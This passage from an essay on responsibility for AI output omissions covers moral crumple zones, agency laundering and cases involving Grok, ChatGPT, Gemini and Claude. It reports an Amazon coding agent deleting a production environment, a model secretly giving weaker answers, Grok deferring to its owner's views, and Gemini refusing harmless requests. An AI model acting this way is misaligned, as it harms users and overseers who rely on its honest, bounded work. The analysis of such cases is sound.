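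List (2019) argues in *Group Responsibility* that certain organised groups can be responsible for their actions over and above their members. Such a group must be a moral agent in its own right. An AI company plausibly is one, since it has procedures for forming judgements, acting on them and revising them. So one can blame the company for its release rule even if Anna, Ben and Carla each did their best. Matthias also focuses on companies, but for different reasons. According to The Irish Times (2023), he thinks closing the responsibility gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple.

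Group responsibility has limits. The newspaper and the AI company have a contract but don't make decisions together, so there is no larger group agent to blame for what they produced between them. And a company that took proper care as a company isn't guilty just because it counts as an agent. List (2021) also applies this thinking to AI systems themselves. Da Silva (2022), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence and liability*, replies that requiring AI to be moral itself would be too onerous, and that agreements to transfer liability work only by relying on the ordinary rules of group responsibility. If that is right, the useful part of List's idea is the older claim that companies are responsible for their own actions.

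### Three Mile Island, Air France 447 and Tempe

A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. Elish argues that the nearest human operator in a highly automated system can similarly protect the technology by absorbing the blame, even if nobody planned it that way.

Her first case is the accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. Early on 28 March 1979, two maintenance workers trying to fix a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the water that carried heat away from the reactor. The reactor shut itself down, as designed. But a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained out, and a backup supply was useless because someone had left its valves closed after a test two days earlier. No indicator in the control room showed this. The operators had no direct reading of the water level, so they inferred from another tank that there was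 too much water and switched off the emergency pumps. Over a third of the core melted.

Within two weeks, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident mainly on human error. A presidential commission described systemic problems but still wrote that the accident would have been minor without the human failures. The operators did make things worse, and Elish doesn't deny it. She objects that people focused on them rather than on the control room's designers, or on the managers who had ignored weeks of trouble with the same pipe and saved money on testing the valves.

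Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot handed control to the pilots and the aircraft's computers stopped preventing dangerous manoeuvres. One of the junior pilots pulled the nose up, which caused a stall, when the correct response was to push it down. Neither pilot could feel the other's movements through his own control stick, and at one point one was pushing while the other pulled. When the nose was at its steepest, the computer treated the reading as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Lowering the nose brought the warning back, so the right action seemed to make matters worse. The aircraft hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze.

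The French investigators named several causes, including the aircraft's feedback to the pilots and the pilots' training. American news reports mostly emphasised the pilots' loss of "cognitive control". CNN mentioned only in the second half of its story that Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, though not yet on this aircraft. Elish adds that pilots who mostly monitor an autopilot lose practice in flying. She also notes that the certification rules count an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a set amount of time to take over, so by that standard only the pilots could have failed.

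In the third case, the operator is harder to excuse. In March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software failed to recognise her as a pedestrian. The Volvo's own automatic braking would probably have stopped the car in time, but it was disabled whenever Uber's software was driving. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking down, and the police concluded that she had been streaming a television show. Within days, the local police chief said that Uber would probably not be at fault and did not rule out charges against the driver. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation.

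Vasquez had one main task, and if the police were right, she wasn't doing it. She deserves some blame. But Uber had asked her to watch a machine that nearly always works and step in at the last moment, which people are known to do badly. It had also switched off a safeguard that did not depend on her attention. A person can be at fault and still be a moral crumple zone, if others treat that fault as a reason to stop asking who else was responsible.

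### Who is the crumple zone in a newsroom?

Elish doesn't apply the term "moral crumple zone" to every automated system. In the 1980s, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents, and the press blamed the computer rather than the technicians. She thinks the timing made a difference, because the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. The technicians also had no way of knowing that anything was wrong, and the machine plainly had not done what it was designed to do. Operators are more likely to be blamed unfairly when the event is sudden and highly public, when they could see that something was wrong but lacked the information or authority to fix it, and when the technology worked as designed, so that the company can call it faultless.

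These circumstances make a crumple zone likely, but a particular person is in one only if they had limited control over what the system did and are taking more of the blame than that control justifies. *The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) sets out three conditions for genuine human oversight, which are also a useful measure of control. The overseer must know what the system is about to do and why, have enough time to evaluate it, and have a power to refuse that the system can't bypass. It seems fair to blame people in proportion to how much of this control they had and failed to use.

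The AI Act now encourages newspapers to have an editor sign off AI-written summaries. If she approves ten a day, has the original articles beside her and can send any summary back, she deserves blame for passing one that drops the road contract. If the newspaper gives her 200 summaries in an eight-hour shift, she has less than two and a half minutes for each. She can probably catch a wrong date in that time, but she won't notice an omission unless she already knows the story. The publisher who set the quota then deserves most of the blame, although the editor's name is on the approval. The editor may still deserve a little if she never told anyone that the job was impossible.

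A content moderator usually has even less control. Suppose the AI company employs people to handle complaints about answers, and a reader reports an answer about Calder. The moderator finds nothing false or abusive in it and closes the complaint, as the guidelines require. When the scandal breaks, the company can truthfully say that a human reviewed the answer. But the moderator could only close or escalate one complaint and had no power over the model. The moderator would deserve blame if the guidelines had said to escalate serious omissions and he or she had neglected to do so.

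Medsker and Virmani think Elish's concept is too narrow for moderators and data labellers, because these workers also do the constant corrective work that prevents most failures, and the AI gets the credit for it. This is a fair complaint about credit and working conditions, but it isn't about unjust blame, and labellers in particular are poor examples of crumple zones in Elish's sense. The contractor who preferred a gentler answer about another politician did so months before anyone asked about Ruth Calder, and no journalist is likely to learn the contractor's name. The company could still blame "the raters" as a group. That would be unfair if they had followed its guidelines. Even if they hadn't, it would be a weak defence, because the company chose them, paid them and decided how to use their ratings.

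An employee who changes a system prompt has much more control than any of these people, because the employee chooses the words and the change takes effect at once for every reader. An employee who secretly added a line to protect the mayor deserves most of the blame. If the employee typed in what the lawyers had asked for, the blame belongs mainly to whoever approved the request. In both cases, one should also ask why a single person could change what thousands of readers see without anybody checking. Companies do sometimes attribute a model's behavior to an employee's change to the system prompt. xAI, for example, has done so for some of the conduct of its chatbot Grok.

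A close parallel outside publishing occurred in December 2025, when Kiro, an Amazon coding agent, was working on a defect in one of the company's cloud services. It decided to delete and rebuild the whole production environment, which caused a 13-hour outage. According to Medsker and Virmani, Amazon blamed user error because an engineer's permissions had been too broad. The company required two people to approve such changes, but had never extended that rule to AI agents. Whoever set the permissions, or decided not to extend the rule, could have prevented the outage, so Medsker and Virmani can't be quite right to call it a failure that no human being could have prevented. Whether Amazon was unfair to the engineer depends on whether the engineer made either of those choices.

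Readers can become crumple zones too. Elish discusses Tesla, whose chief executive, Elon Musk, said in 2015 that drivers could almost take their hands off the wheel but had to keep them there and remained responsible. A notice telling readers to check an assistant's answers similarly advertises the convenience while leaving the risk with them. Such a notice is reasonable for false statements that readers can look up, but nearly useless for omissions, because readers who knew what to check for would have little need to ask the assistant.

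### Agency laundering and *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

Rubel, Castro and Pham introduced the idea of agency laundering in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies* (2019). An organisation launders its agency when it obscures its responsibility for a task by handing the task to some process and treating that process as fit for it, for instance by presenting it as neutral or reliable. Other people then can't easily demand an account. One of their cases is Facebook, whose automated system had offered advertisers anti-Semitic categories of users to target. An algorithm did produce the categories, but saying so draws attention away from the people who decided to let it.

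This differs from a responsibility gap because it requires a responsible party whose part is hidden. It is also a separate wrong from the original harm, since it deprives people of an answer. *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making*, on the American Philosophical Association's blog, gives the example of a rejected loan application. An applicant can ask a human adviser for reasons and complain to a supervisor if the reasons are bad. When a computer decides, the applicant may not know how the decision was made or whom to petition. The article also quotes a 1979 IBM presentation slide that begins "a computer can never be held accountable".

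*Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 Canadian decision, is often cited as an attempt to hold a chatbot accountable. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. *Can we blame a chatbot if it goes wrong?* (Kang, 2024) recounts that the chatbot advised him to buy a full-price ticket and apply for a refund of the difference later. Air Canada then refused the refund because its policy did not allow one. Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which rejected Air Canada's argument that it was not responsible for what the chatbot had said and awarded him C$812. The tribunal treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website and held the company responsible for all the information there, whether from a static page or a chatbot.

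Kang writes that the airline called its chatbot a separate legal entity, as do Medsker and Virmani. The tribunal said more cautiously that Air Canada was "in effect" suggesting this, and that the airline had not explained why it should not be liable for information from its agents, including a chatbot. So the famous phrase may be the tribunal's summary of a poor argument rather than a theory the airline's lawyers had worked out.

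The case fits most of the definition of agency laundering. Air Canada was responsible for telling customers about its fares, gave part of that task to a chatbot, and implied that the chatbot was reliable by putting it on its own website. When the information turned out to be wrong, the airline tried to treat the chatbot as a separate party. But it made this argument openly, before a tribunal that could see who ran the website, and it deceived nobody, so this is best described as attempted laundering. The attempt might well have worked on a customer who accepted the first refusal, which is probably how most laundering succeeds.

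The tribunal could decide the case without knowing why the chatbot had made the mistake. Medsker and Virmani point out how favourable the conditions were: one identifiable victim, a discrete loss, a simple chain of causes and a tribunal able to hear the claim. A reader who never learned about the road contract is easy to identify but has none of the other advantages.

Suppose this reader writes to the newspaper, which replies that the assistant generates its answers automatically and the newsroom has no influence over them. If the lawyers' line in the system prompt caused the omission, this is agency laundering, and it succeeds because the reader cannot see the prompt. If the developer's tuning caused it, the reply is more honest about the wording of the answer but still hides the newspaper's decision to put the assistant on its site. In that case, an honest reply would be that the newspaper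 chose the assistant, does not yet know why the contract was missing, and has asked the developer.

A change in the law could make the separate-entity argument less absurd. According to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026), officials in Delaware, where about two-thirds of Fortune 500 companies are incorporated, unveiled a plan in July 2026 for a new legal structure, the AIC, that would give corporate personhood to firms that run autonomously. As described, the plan covers whole firms rather than a chatbot on an airline's website, so it would not have helped Air Canada.

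It could still matter for publishing. If an autonomously run firm operated a news site, someone the site defamed might have to sue the firm rather than the people who set it up. This isn't necessarily laundering, since ordinary companies are also legally separate from their owners and can be sued. It would become laundering if the founders chose the sources, wrote the system prompt and then pointed to the AIC whenever someone asked about either. Victims might also get no compensation if the firm had no money. Legal personhood can settle whom to sue, but it doesn't show that the software made a choice that no human has to give reasons for.

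### Whom people blame

Elish expects public opinion about blame to influence official reports and legal rules, and she warns that people may not use their legal rights if they believe they were at fault. Whom people blame therefore matters, even if they are mistaken.

In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad and colleagues (2020) presented people with hypothetical crashes in which a car controlled jointly by a human and a machine killed a pedestrian. When only one of the two had made an error, participants blamed that one more. When both had made errors, they blamed the machine less. This is roughly what one would expect if moral crumple zones form in people's minds as well as in newspapers. The researchers feared that juries would be too lenient towards faulty automation.

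*Algorithmic discrimination causes less moral outrage than human discrimination* (Bigman et al., 2023) reports eight studies on sex discrimination in hiring. Participants were less outraged when an algorithm had discriminated than when a person had, mainly because they did not think the algorithm had prejudiced motives. That reaction is reasonable, since a program presumably doesn't hate women. Participants also considered the company less liable, but this doesn't follow from the algorithm's lack of motives, because a company can still be careless with a program that has none. Their view of liability could encourage an employer to launder its agency through an algorithm.

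More recent work on chatbots suggests that whom people blame depends heavily on how a case is framed. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (Kieserman, Mai and colleagues, 2026) summarises mixed earlier findings. People may blame the company when a chatbot provides customer service. When Microsoft's chatbot Tay became notorious, some of the public blame moved from the company to the program or to the hostile users who had provoked it. Users of Replika, a companion app, tended to blame the developers. People who are unhappy with recommendations often blame "the algorithm" rather than the platform that owns it.

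Kieserman and colleagues studied Character.AI, where users design chatbots for other users to talk to. In 2,078 posts from Reddit forums, they found no clear consensus about whether the platform, the chatbot's creator or the person chatting with it was responsible for unwanted output. The study was not an experiment, and people who post about a chatbot on Reddit may differ from its other users. Still, it is closer to ordinary use than a study of an invented car crash. The division of labour also resembles the newspaper's, in that one company supplies the model, someone else writes the instructions and a third person asks the questions.

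None of this work can establish who is actually to blame. In the crash studies, the researchers tell participants who made which error, so the answers show how people divide blame once they have that information. In the Calder case, outsiders don't have it. Participants also react to a visible harm, such as a death or an unfair rejection, but people can't react to an omission until someone points it out. Even if every resident of the county blamed the editor, that would only be evidence of what they think, and it wouldn't change the fact that she had less than two and a half minutes for each of the 200 summaries she had to approve.

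## Whether it matters if the cause was a policy, a training artifact or a filter

When a model leaves out something important, "policy" and "training artifact" describe whether anyone chose the omission, while "filter" names a layer that can produce it, so the three aren't alternatives. A filter can carry out a policy, but it can also misfire and block something that nobody wanted to block. A company can also train a policy into the model's weights without using a filter. Other possible causes are the system prompt and the search tool, either of which could be why an answer about Ruth Calder omits the road contract.

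### Choice and layer

It is clearer to ask separately whether anyone chose the result and whether it arose inside or outside the model's weights. All four combinations have occurred in ChatGPT.

| | Inside the weights | Outside the weights |
|---|---|---|
| **Chosen** | A playful style, in the "Nerdy" personality | The block on the name Brian Hood |
| **Not chosen** | A habit of mentioning goblins | The block on the name David Mayer |

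OpenAI used to let ChatGPT's users choose among personalities, including one called Nerdy. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the company made Nerdy playful on purpose, giving it its own system prompt and rewarding playful language in training. But the reward tended to give higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins, which nobody at OpenAI had intended. Nerdy accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. These mentions also spread to answers outside the Nerdy personality.

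ChatGPT's blocks on the names of David Mayer and Hood, an Australian mayor, seem to have come from the same filter. Somebody presumably decided to block Hood's name as part of the settlement that Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) describes, but OpenAI later called the block on Mayer's name a mistake.

Knowing whether the cause was a policy, a training artifact or a filter therefore doesn't settle whether anyone chose the result. The cause still matters because it affects who can change the result and how fast. OpenAI lifted the Mayer block about a week after someone asked about it on Reddit, whereas the goblins lasted for months and turned up again in the next model.

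People choose rules more often than results, so "chosen" also needs a careful definition. The newspaper's lawyers weren't thinking about a road contract when they asked for a line about unproven accusations. It seems fair to call a result chosen if somebody wanted it, or wanted a rule that plainly covers it. The contract is a borderline case because it is unclear whether an allegation in an auditor's public report counts as unproven.

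### Explanations from Google and OpenAI

In February 2024, Google added a feature to its Gemini app that drew pictures of people, then switched it off within about three weeks because some of the pictures were historically inaccurate or offensive. Raghavan (2024), in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, gave the company's explanation. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, since someone who asks for football players may not want them all to be of one ethnicity, but the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". Over time, the model had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

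On this account, Google chose a policy of variety, and that policy produced inaccurate historical pictures that Google did not choose. Describing the pictures as only a policy or only an artifact would therefore be misleading.

Outsiders could see the pictures and that the feature had gone, but they could not check what Google had meant to do. Nor could they tell which layer had produced the pictures, because "tuned" might refer to training or to instructions that the product added to users' requests. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff in a memo quoted by Michigan Public (2024) that the bias was "completely unacceptable", and promised new product guidelines and a better launch process as well as technical changes. Guidelines and launch processes govern what people decide, so Google apparently did not regard the problem as only a technical accident.

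OpenAI gave two explanations of the David Mayer block, both recorded in the AI Incident Database. It first said that ChatGPT might sometimes withhold information about people to protect their privacy, and later that one of its tools had "mistakenly flagged this name". The first sounds like a policy and the second like an accident, but both could be true. The New York Times' *Why Wouldn’t ChatGPT Say This Dead Professor’s Name?* (2024) reports OpenAI as saying that the tool had flagged the name for privacy protection, so the tool may have applied a policy on privacy to someone it was not meant to cover. OpenAI would not say whether the block was connected to a theatre professor of that name, who had trouble with travel and bank transactions because a Chechen rebel on a watch list had once used "David Mayer" as an alias.

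Anyone with the app could reproduce the error. Users could see that the name worked again by 3 December, while five others, including Hood's, still ended the conversation. This is some evidence for OpenAI's account, since a company would probably fix a mistake and keep the blocks it wanted. But it is weak evidence about why each of the five names was blocked. Techdirt suggests that the block on Guido Scorza, an Italian data protection expert, followed a request to delete his data. Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard law professor, said he had never asked for a block and didn't know why there was one.

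### Grok in 2025

In February 2025, users of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, found a line in its system prompt instructing it to ignore all sources that mention Musk or Donald Trump spreading misinformation. Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, quotes xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin as saying that an employee had made the change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". Babuschkin also said that Musk was not involved and that xAI removed the line once people pointed it out. According to eWeek, he added that code reviewers had missed the change.

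Somebody clearly chose this result, though xAI's defence was that the company hadn't. Users could read the line in the prompt, which xAI left visible, but they had only Babuschkin's word for who had written it and why.

Removing the line didn't fully restore the earlier answers. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that Grok stayed softer on Musk and Trump in tests that April, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suspects that xAI was also shaping the answers in other ways, such as further tuning. An ordinary model update might have had the same effect without anyone intending it. But if xAI tuned the weights to protect Musk, deleting the line removed only the visible part of the policy.

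On 14 May, Grok began to answer questions about baseball and dogs with remarks on "white genocide" in South Africa. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s xAI Says ‘Unauthorized Modification’ Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy* quotes a statement in which xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt. xAI said the change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic and violated company policy. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* adds that whoever made the change had got around the review process. Again, someone had chosen the result, or something close to it, but xAI didn't name the person, so outsiders couldn't check how much authority that person had. xAI promised to publish its prompts from then on.

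In July, Grok posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler. Musk first attributed this to Grok being "too compliant to user prompts". A few days later, xAI said that a code update on 7 July had unexpectedly restored deprecated instructions, which were live for 16 hours (Engadget, *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*). In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), xAI said it had run experiments to find the lines responsible. One of those lines described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".

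If that is right, somebody at xAI once wrote those lines on purpose, somebody later withdrew them, and a software error restored them, so nobody chose the result in July and it arose outside the weights. But a deliberate policy may also have caused the result, either alone or together with the error. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that over the 4 July weekend xAI had changed Grok's public instructions to say that it should "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". The line that xAI blamed was missing from the history of its published prompts, as Willison pointed out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, so the public had only the company's word for the accidental cause.

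The same month, users noticed that the new Grok 4 model often searched for Musk's posts before answering questions on subjects like abortion or Gaza. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) found no instruction to do this in the system prompt, though the behavior looks like a policy of deferring to the owner. xAI's explanation, which Willison (2025) quotes, was that the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions and that xAI had made it, so it looked up what xAI or Musk had said. xAI wrote that this was not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI", changed the prompt and promised to fix the model itself. The case is probably a training artifact. That isn't certain, because users could see the searches in Grok's log but not whether anyone had rewarded such deference in training.

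### A policy that could pass for a weakness

In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a restriction on requests about developing frontier language models, such as building the infrastructure to train them. The product would give a less useful answer without telling the user, who could easily have mistaken this for a lack of skill. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the methods Anthropic listed in its system card, the document describing a model's safety tests. They included changing the prompt, using steering vectors, which shift the model's internal activity while it runs, and fine-tuning a small number of parameters. A single policy could thus be implemented both inside and outside the model's weights.

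Anthropic estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Outsiders knew of it only because Anthropic had disclosed it in a paragraph of a 319-page document. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) describes the protests that began within hours and the apology a day after the release. Anthropic kept the restriction but made it visible. According to the revised *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026), a request that triggers the safeguard goes to an older Opus model instead.

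The problem with the weakened answer, as with the paragraph about Ruth Calder, was that it looked complete. A user who sees that a product is withholding something can look elsewhere, whatever the reason for withholding it.

### The case for counting only chosen results

Google, OpenAI and xAI each defended themselves by saying that nobody with the authority to choose the result had chosen it. This defence has a serious argument behind it. Even if omitting the road contract counts as an editorial decision, calling it the company's decision implies that it came from a judgement by people at the company. If a fault in the printing press blanks out a paragraph, nobody thinks the editor cut it, and on this view a training artifact is like that fault.

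Gary Watson's idea of attributability supports the argument, since the goblins show nothing about OpenAI's values. In practice, critics who treat every artifact as a policy will also see political designs in accidents and demand the withdrawal of rules that don't exist. A policy is also a better guide to the future, because a company that has decided to leave out accusations of corruption will probably do so in its next model, while one that does it by accident may be glad to stop.

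All of this is persuasive about what a result reveals about a company's motives, but less so about what the company must answer for, because people often have to justify things they didn't want to happen.

### Side effects and careless choices of data

We usually hold people responsible for the side effects of their decisions as well as the results they wanted. A council that closes a street to make it quieter has to answer for the traffic jams in the next street. By that standard, Google is responsible for the historically inaccurate images its tuning produced, as well as the varied football teams it wanted.

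Responsibility depends on whether the company could have foreseen the effect. Raghavan wrote that someone who asks for people in a particular historical context should "absolutely" get an accurate picture. That exception is easier to state after a scandal than before one, but historical scenes are an obvious request, and a few dozen tests would probably have exposed the problem. Nobody could have predicted that rewarding playfulness would produce references to goblins, and at most OpenAI could have expected some verbal tics. A side effect seems to count as part of the original choice if reasonable testing would have revealed it.

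Developers sometimes fail to foresee a result because they haven't checked for it. OpenAI explains that a model's answers can become training examples, which reinforces the model's habits. When the company later searched the examples used to tune GPT-5.5, it found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and then of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. It could presumably have searched earlier, but it had little reason to when the worst outcome was an out-of-place creature in an answer. If the same process had spread a habit of leaving out corruption allegations, the failure to search would be much harder to excuse. How much care we can demand of a company depends on how serious the result would be and how easily the company could have caught it.

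The cause of an editorial decision can also lie outside the model's weights. According to xAI, reviewers missed the February line, and a routine update restored instructions that the company had already abandoned. These are ordinary software failures that have little to do with neural networks.

Negligence does not turn the result into a choice. A newsroom that loses a reporter's notes has been careless, but it hasn't decided to suppress the story. Only results the company chose express its editorial judgement, but it is also responsible for results caused by its carelessness.

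### When a known artifact becomes a choice

An editor who learns that software has dropped a paragraph from an online article and doesn't restore it can no longer blame the software. Similarly, once a company knows about a training artifact in its model, can do something about it and has had time to act, leaving it in place is a choice, which can be called adoption.

A company can adopt a pattern without knowing its cause. In November 2025, OpenAI had measured a 175% rise in the use of "goblin" after the launch of GPT-5.1. It didn't know the cause, but it judged that the numbers were not especially alarming. From then on, the pattern continued with OpenAI's consent. That was a reasonable decision about a harmless quirk. A company that adopts a pattern is answerable for it, but whether it also deserves blame depends on its reasons.

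The blocked names are a more serious case. By early December 2024, reporters had asked OpenAI about the blocks, and it had fixed the one on Mayer but not the one on Zittrain. Even if Zittrain's name got onto the list by accident, OpenAI was now choosing to keep it there. Jonathan Turley, another law professor on the list, had a stronger complaint. ChatGPT had invented a sexual harassment scandal about him, and he told The New York Times that academics in his position were then "effectively erased by the program after the error was raised".

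A company can adopt a pattern only if it knows about it. One complaint about one answer usually isn't enough, because answers vary at random, but it gives the company a reason to ask the question several more times. A general admission isn't enough either. Raghavan warned that Gemini would sometimes produce inaccurate or offensive results, but Google didn't adopt every later mistake by saying so. A lawyer's letter may be better proof that the company knew, but a reader's complaint can inform it just as well if somebody reads it. Aaronson and Moreno (2026), in *Do Chatbot Developers Act Responsibly toward their Users?*, found that none of four developers, including OpenAI, Google and xAI, said on its website who in the company was accountable for responsible AI. A company shouldn't be able to delay adoption by giving people nobody to write to.

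The incidents suggest that no single deadline for corrections would work, because one long enough for retraining would be far too long for a filter. xAI removed the February line as soon as users complained, and changed Grok 4's prompt within days of the first reports about its searches. OpenAI took about a week to fix the David Mayer filter. The goblins took far longer. OpenAI noticed them in November, retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March and removed the reward, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it had the habit too.

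It makes more sense to base the time a company has to act on the quickest adequate fix than on the full repair. OpenAI couldn't quickly retrain GPT-5.5, but it could add an instruction about goblins to the prompt of Codex, its coding tool. On this view, adoption begins once the company has had time to confirm the pattern and take the quickest step that would substantially help, but hasn't done so. For a serious omission, the company might have a few days, or a few hours in the last week of an election campaign.

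A quick patch may not reach every product that uses a model. Anthropic reported in its system card that the model behind Fable 5 had become worse in some conversations about suicide and self-harm. Anthropic had largely dealt with this by changing the system prompt of its own app, claude.ai, and was working on the training of later models. A business that builds its own product on the model writes its own prompt, so it may not get the same protection. For those products, the developer is knowingly supplying a model with the training artifact. It has a duty at least to warn those businesses, and the system card does this only for those that read it.

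If adoption depends on knowledge, a company could avoid it by never testing anything. Such a company would still be negligent. Responsibility has to rest on negligence as well as adoption, because otherwise the companies that tested least would be responsible for the least.

### An artifact that nobody can safely remove

Suppose the developer finds that its model leaves out a third of the most serious allegations about local officials, and that training it to include them also makes it invent others. This is a realistic worry, since ChatGPT invented allegations about Hood and Turley. If the developer leaves the model unchanged, has it adopted the omissions?

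A company that cannot remove a training artifact has arguably not chosen it, but it nearly always has some other way to respond. It can tell users about the omissions, keep the product away from the subject or withdraw the feature, as Google did when it stopped Gemini from drawing people at all. When a company says that it cannot remove an artifact, it usually means that it cannot do so and keep offering the same product.

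If every alternative is worse, the company has still adopted the omissions by choosing to accept them, but it chose well and is not to blame. It should then be able to give its reasons, ideally with figures for how many true and false allegations the omissions keep from readers.

The Fable 5 case is a good argument for making such reasons public. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic's reason for hiding its safeguards. People can probe a visible safeguard, so it takes longer to make one robust, whereas a hidden one can be narrower and catch fewer harmless requests. The trade-off was real, but Anthropic said it had made the wrong one almost as soon as outsiders could argue about it.

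A company that knows about an artifact does not adopt it if the company has lost control of the model. DeepSeek, for example, cannot recall the copies of its R1 model that people have downloaded. If it discovered an artifact in R1, it could issue a warning and a better version. After that, anyone who knowingly kept using an old copy would be the one keeping the artifact in place.

### The road contract under each cause

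If the lawyers' line in the system prompt caused the model to leave the contract out of its answer about Ruth Calder, the newspaper is responsible for the omission from the first day, because it chose the rule. Either the rule covers the auditor's allegation, or the omission is a side effect that any political reporter could have predicted.

If the AI company's filter deleted the sentence because Peter Calder had complained, the company chose to suppress his name and could easily have foreseen a gap in answers about his sister. If the complaint came from another Peter Calder, a dentist in a different county, nobody chose the gap, though the company chose a filter that cannot distinguish people with the same name.

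Responsibility is harder to judge when the omission comes from tuning. If the guidelines told raters to mark down accusations against named people, the omission comes from a policy trained into the weights. If the raters did this on their own, the omission is a training artifact, and the developer is at first responsible only for any failure to test for it. Once a test has shown the pattern, the developer is also responsible for keeping it.

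Missing training data might also reflect a choice, for example if the developer had excluded local newspapers to avoid copyright claims. If the corpus happened to contain little about Calder's county, nobody chose that gap, and the developer of a general model was hardly careless to leave it. The newspaper would be careless to rely on that model for county news without giving it the paper's archive.

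The newspaper provided the archive. If the audit story was missing because the search tool passes on only five articles, an engineer set that limit without deciding to omit anything. The newspaper has the least excuse for delaying a fix in this case, because someone can change the five to a ten in minutes.

Suppose the reader complains on a Monday. The newspaper can put the same question to the assistant twenty times and see how often the contract is missing. Whichever layer is at fault, it can place a link to the audit story beside the assistant's answers that afternoon. If it has done nothing by Friday, it has adopted the omission, even if the developer's tuning was the cause. The developer's time to respond starts when the newspaper passes on the results. Retraining the model may reasonably take months, but the developer can warn its other customers sooner. The cause makes a great difference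 to who deserved blame before the complaint, but whatever it was, by Friday the newspaper owes the reader either the missing allegation or its reasons for leaving it out.

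## What outsiders can find out about the cause of a decision

Most people who want to know why the newspaper's assistant left out the road contract are outsiders who can question the product and read its answers but can't inspect the layers behind them. The newspaper is also an outsider to the model, which it rents.

### Why the outputs may not settle the cause

If a line in the system prompt and a habit learned in tuning would produce the same answers, at the same rates, to every possible question, outsiders could not tell from the answers which one caused a decision. Statisticians call this an identification problem. Unlike a shortage of data, it cannot be solved by collecting more data of the same kind.

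An observation favours one cause over another only if it is more probable under that cause. If a filter and the tuning are equally likely to produce an answer that omits the contract, seeing such an answer does not change the odds between them. An outsider therefore has to find cases where the possible causes would produce different results.

*Can adversarial attacks by large language models be attributed?* (Cebrian, Abeliuk and Telle, 2024) proves a formal result about a related problem, how to tell which model wrote a text. An observer who eventually sees every text a model can produce, but not how often each one appears, may be unable to tell two models apart if they can produce the same texts and differ only in how often they do so. A real auditor can do better by counting how often each text appears, but counting doesn't help if two layers produce the same texts equally often.

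In practice, layers seldom behave alike in every circumstance, and researchers have used the differences to study political censorship in Chinese models in particular.

### What each kind of test can separate

The simplest test is to ask the same question many times. A model picks its words partly at random, so a habit in the weights tends to show up in only some answers, whereas a program that checks the user's question should give the same result every time. Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, put 80 sensitive queries to five Chinese chat services, in English and in both Chinese scripts, five times each. They recorded the traffic between browser and service, which showed whether a block came before the model answered, during the web search or after the model had begun to write. Four of the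 services each blocked the same Chinese-language queries at the input stage in all five rounds. Output blocks were much less regular. Across the services, 349 queries triggered one at least once, but only 29 did so every time.

An output filter may block some attempts and not others, because the model's answer varies each time. Refusal on every attempt therefore suggests a check on the question, but if only some attempts are refused, the cause could be the weights or a filter on the answers.

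The wording of a refusal is also a clue to its cause. Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, distinguish error messages, canned refusals (the same text in reply to many different questions) and generated refusals, which vary. They assume that errors and canned refusals come from a moderation rule outside the model, and generated ones from tuning. This is a reasonable rule of thumb, but a company can also train a model to give canned responses. Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, found that the downloadable weights of DeepSeek's R1 produce them. R1 normally writes out some reasoning before it answers, but on sensitive Chinese topics it often skips this and either recites the government's position or gives a short refusal. Of roughly 10,000 English prompts that triggered one of these responses, 97.3% produced the government's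 position.

An error code from the server is better evidence of a filter. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), which tested how models discuss Taiwan's sovereignty, attributes the errors Qwen3 Max returned on sensitive prompts to a filter that stopped the prompts before they reached the model.

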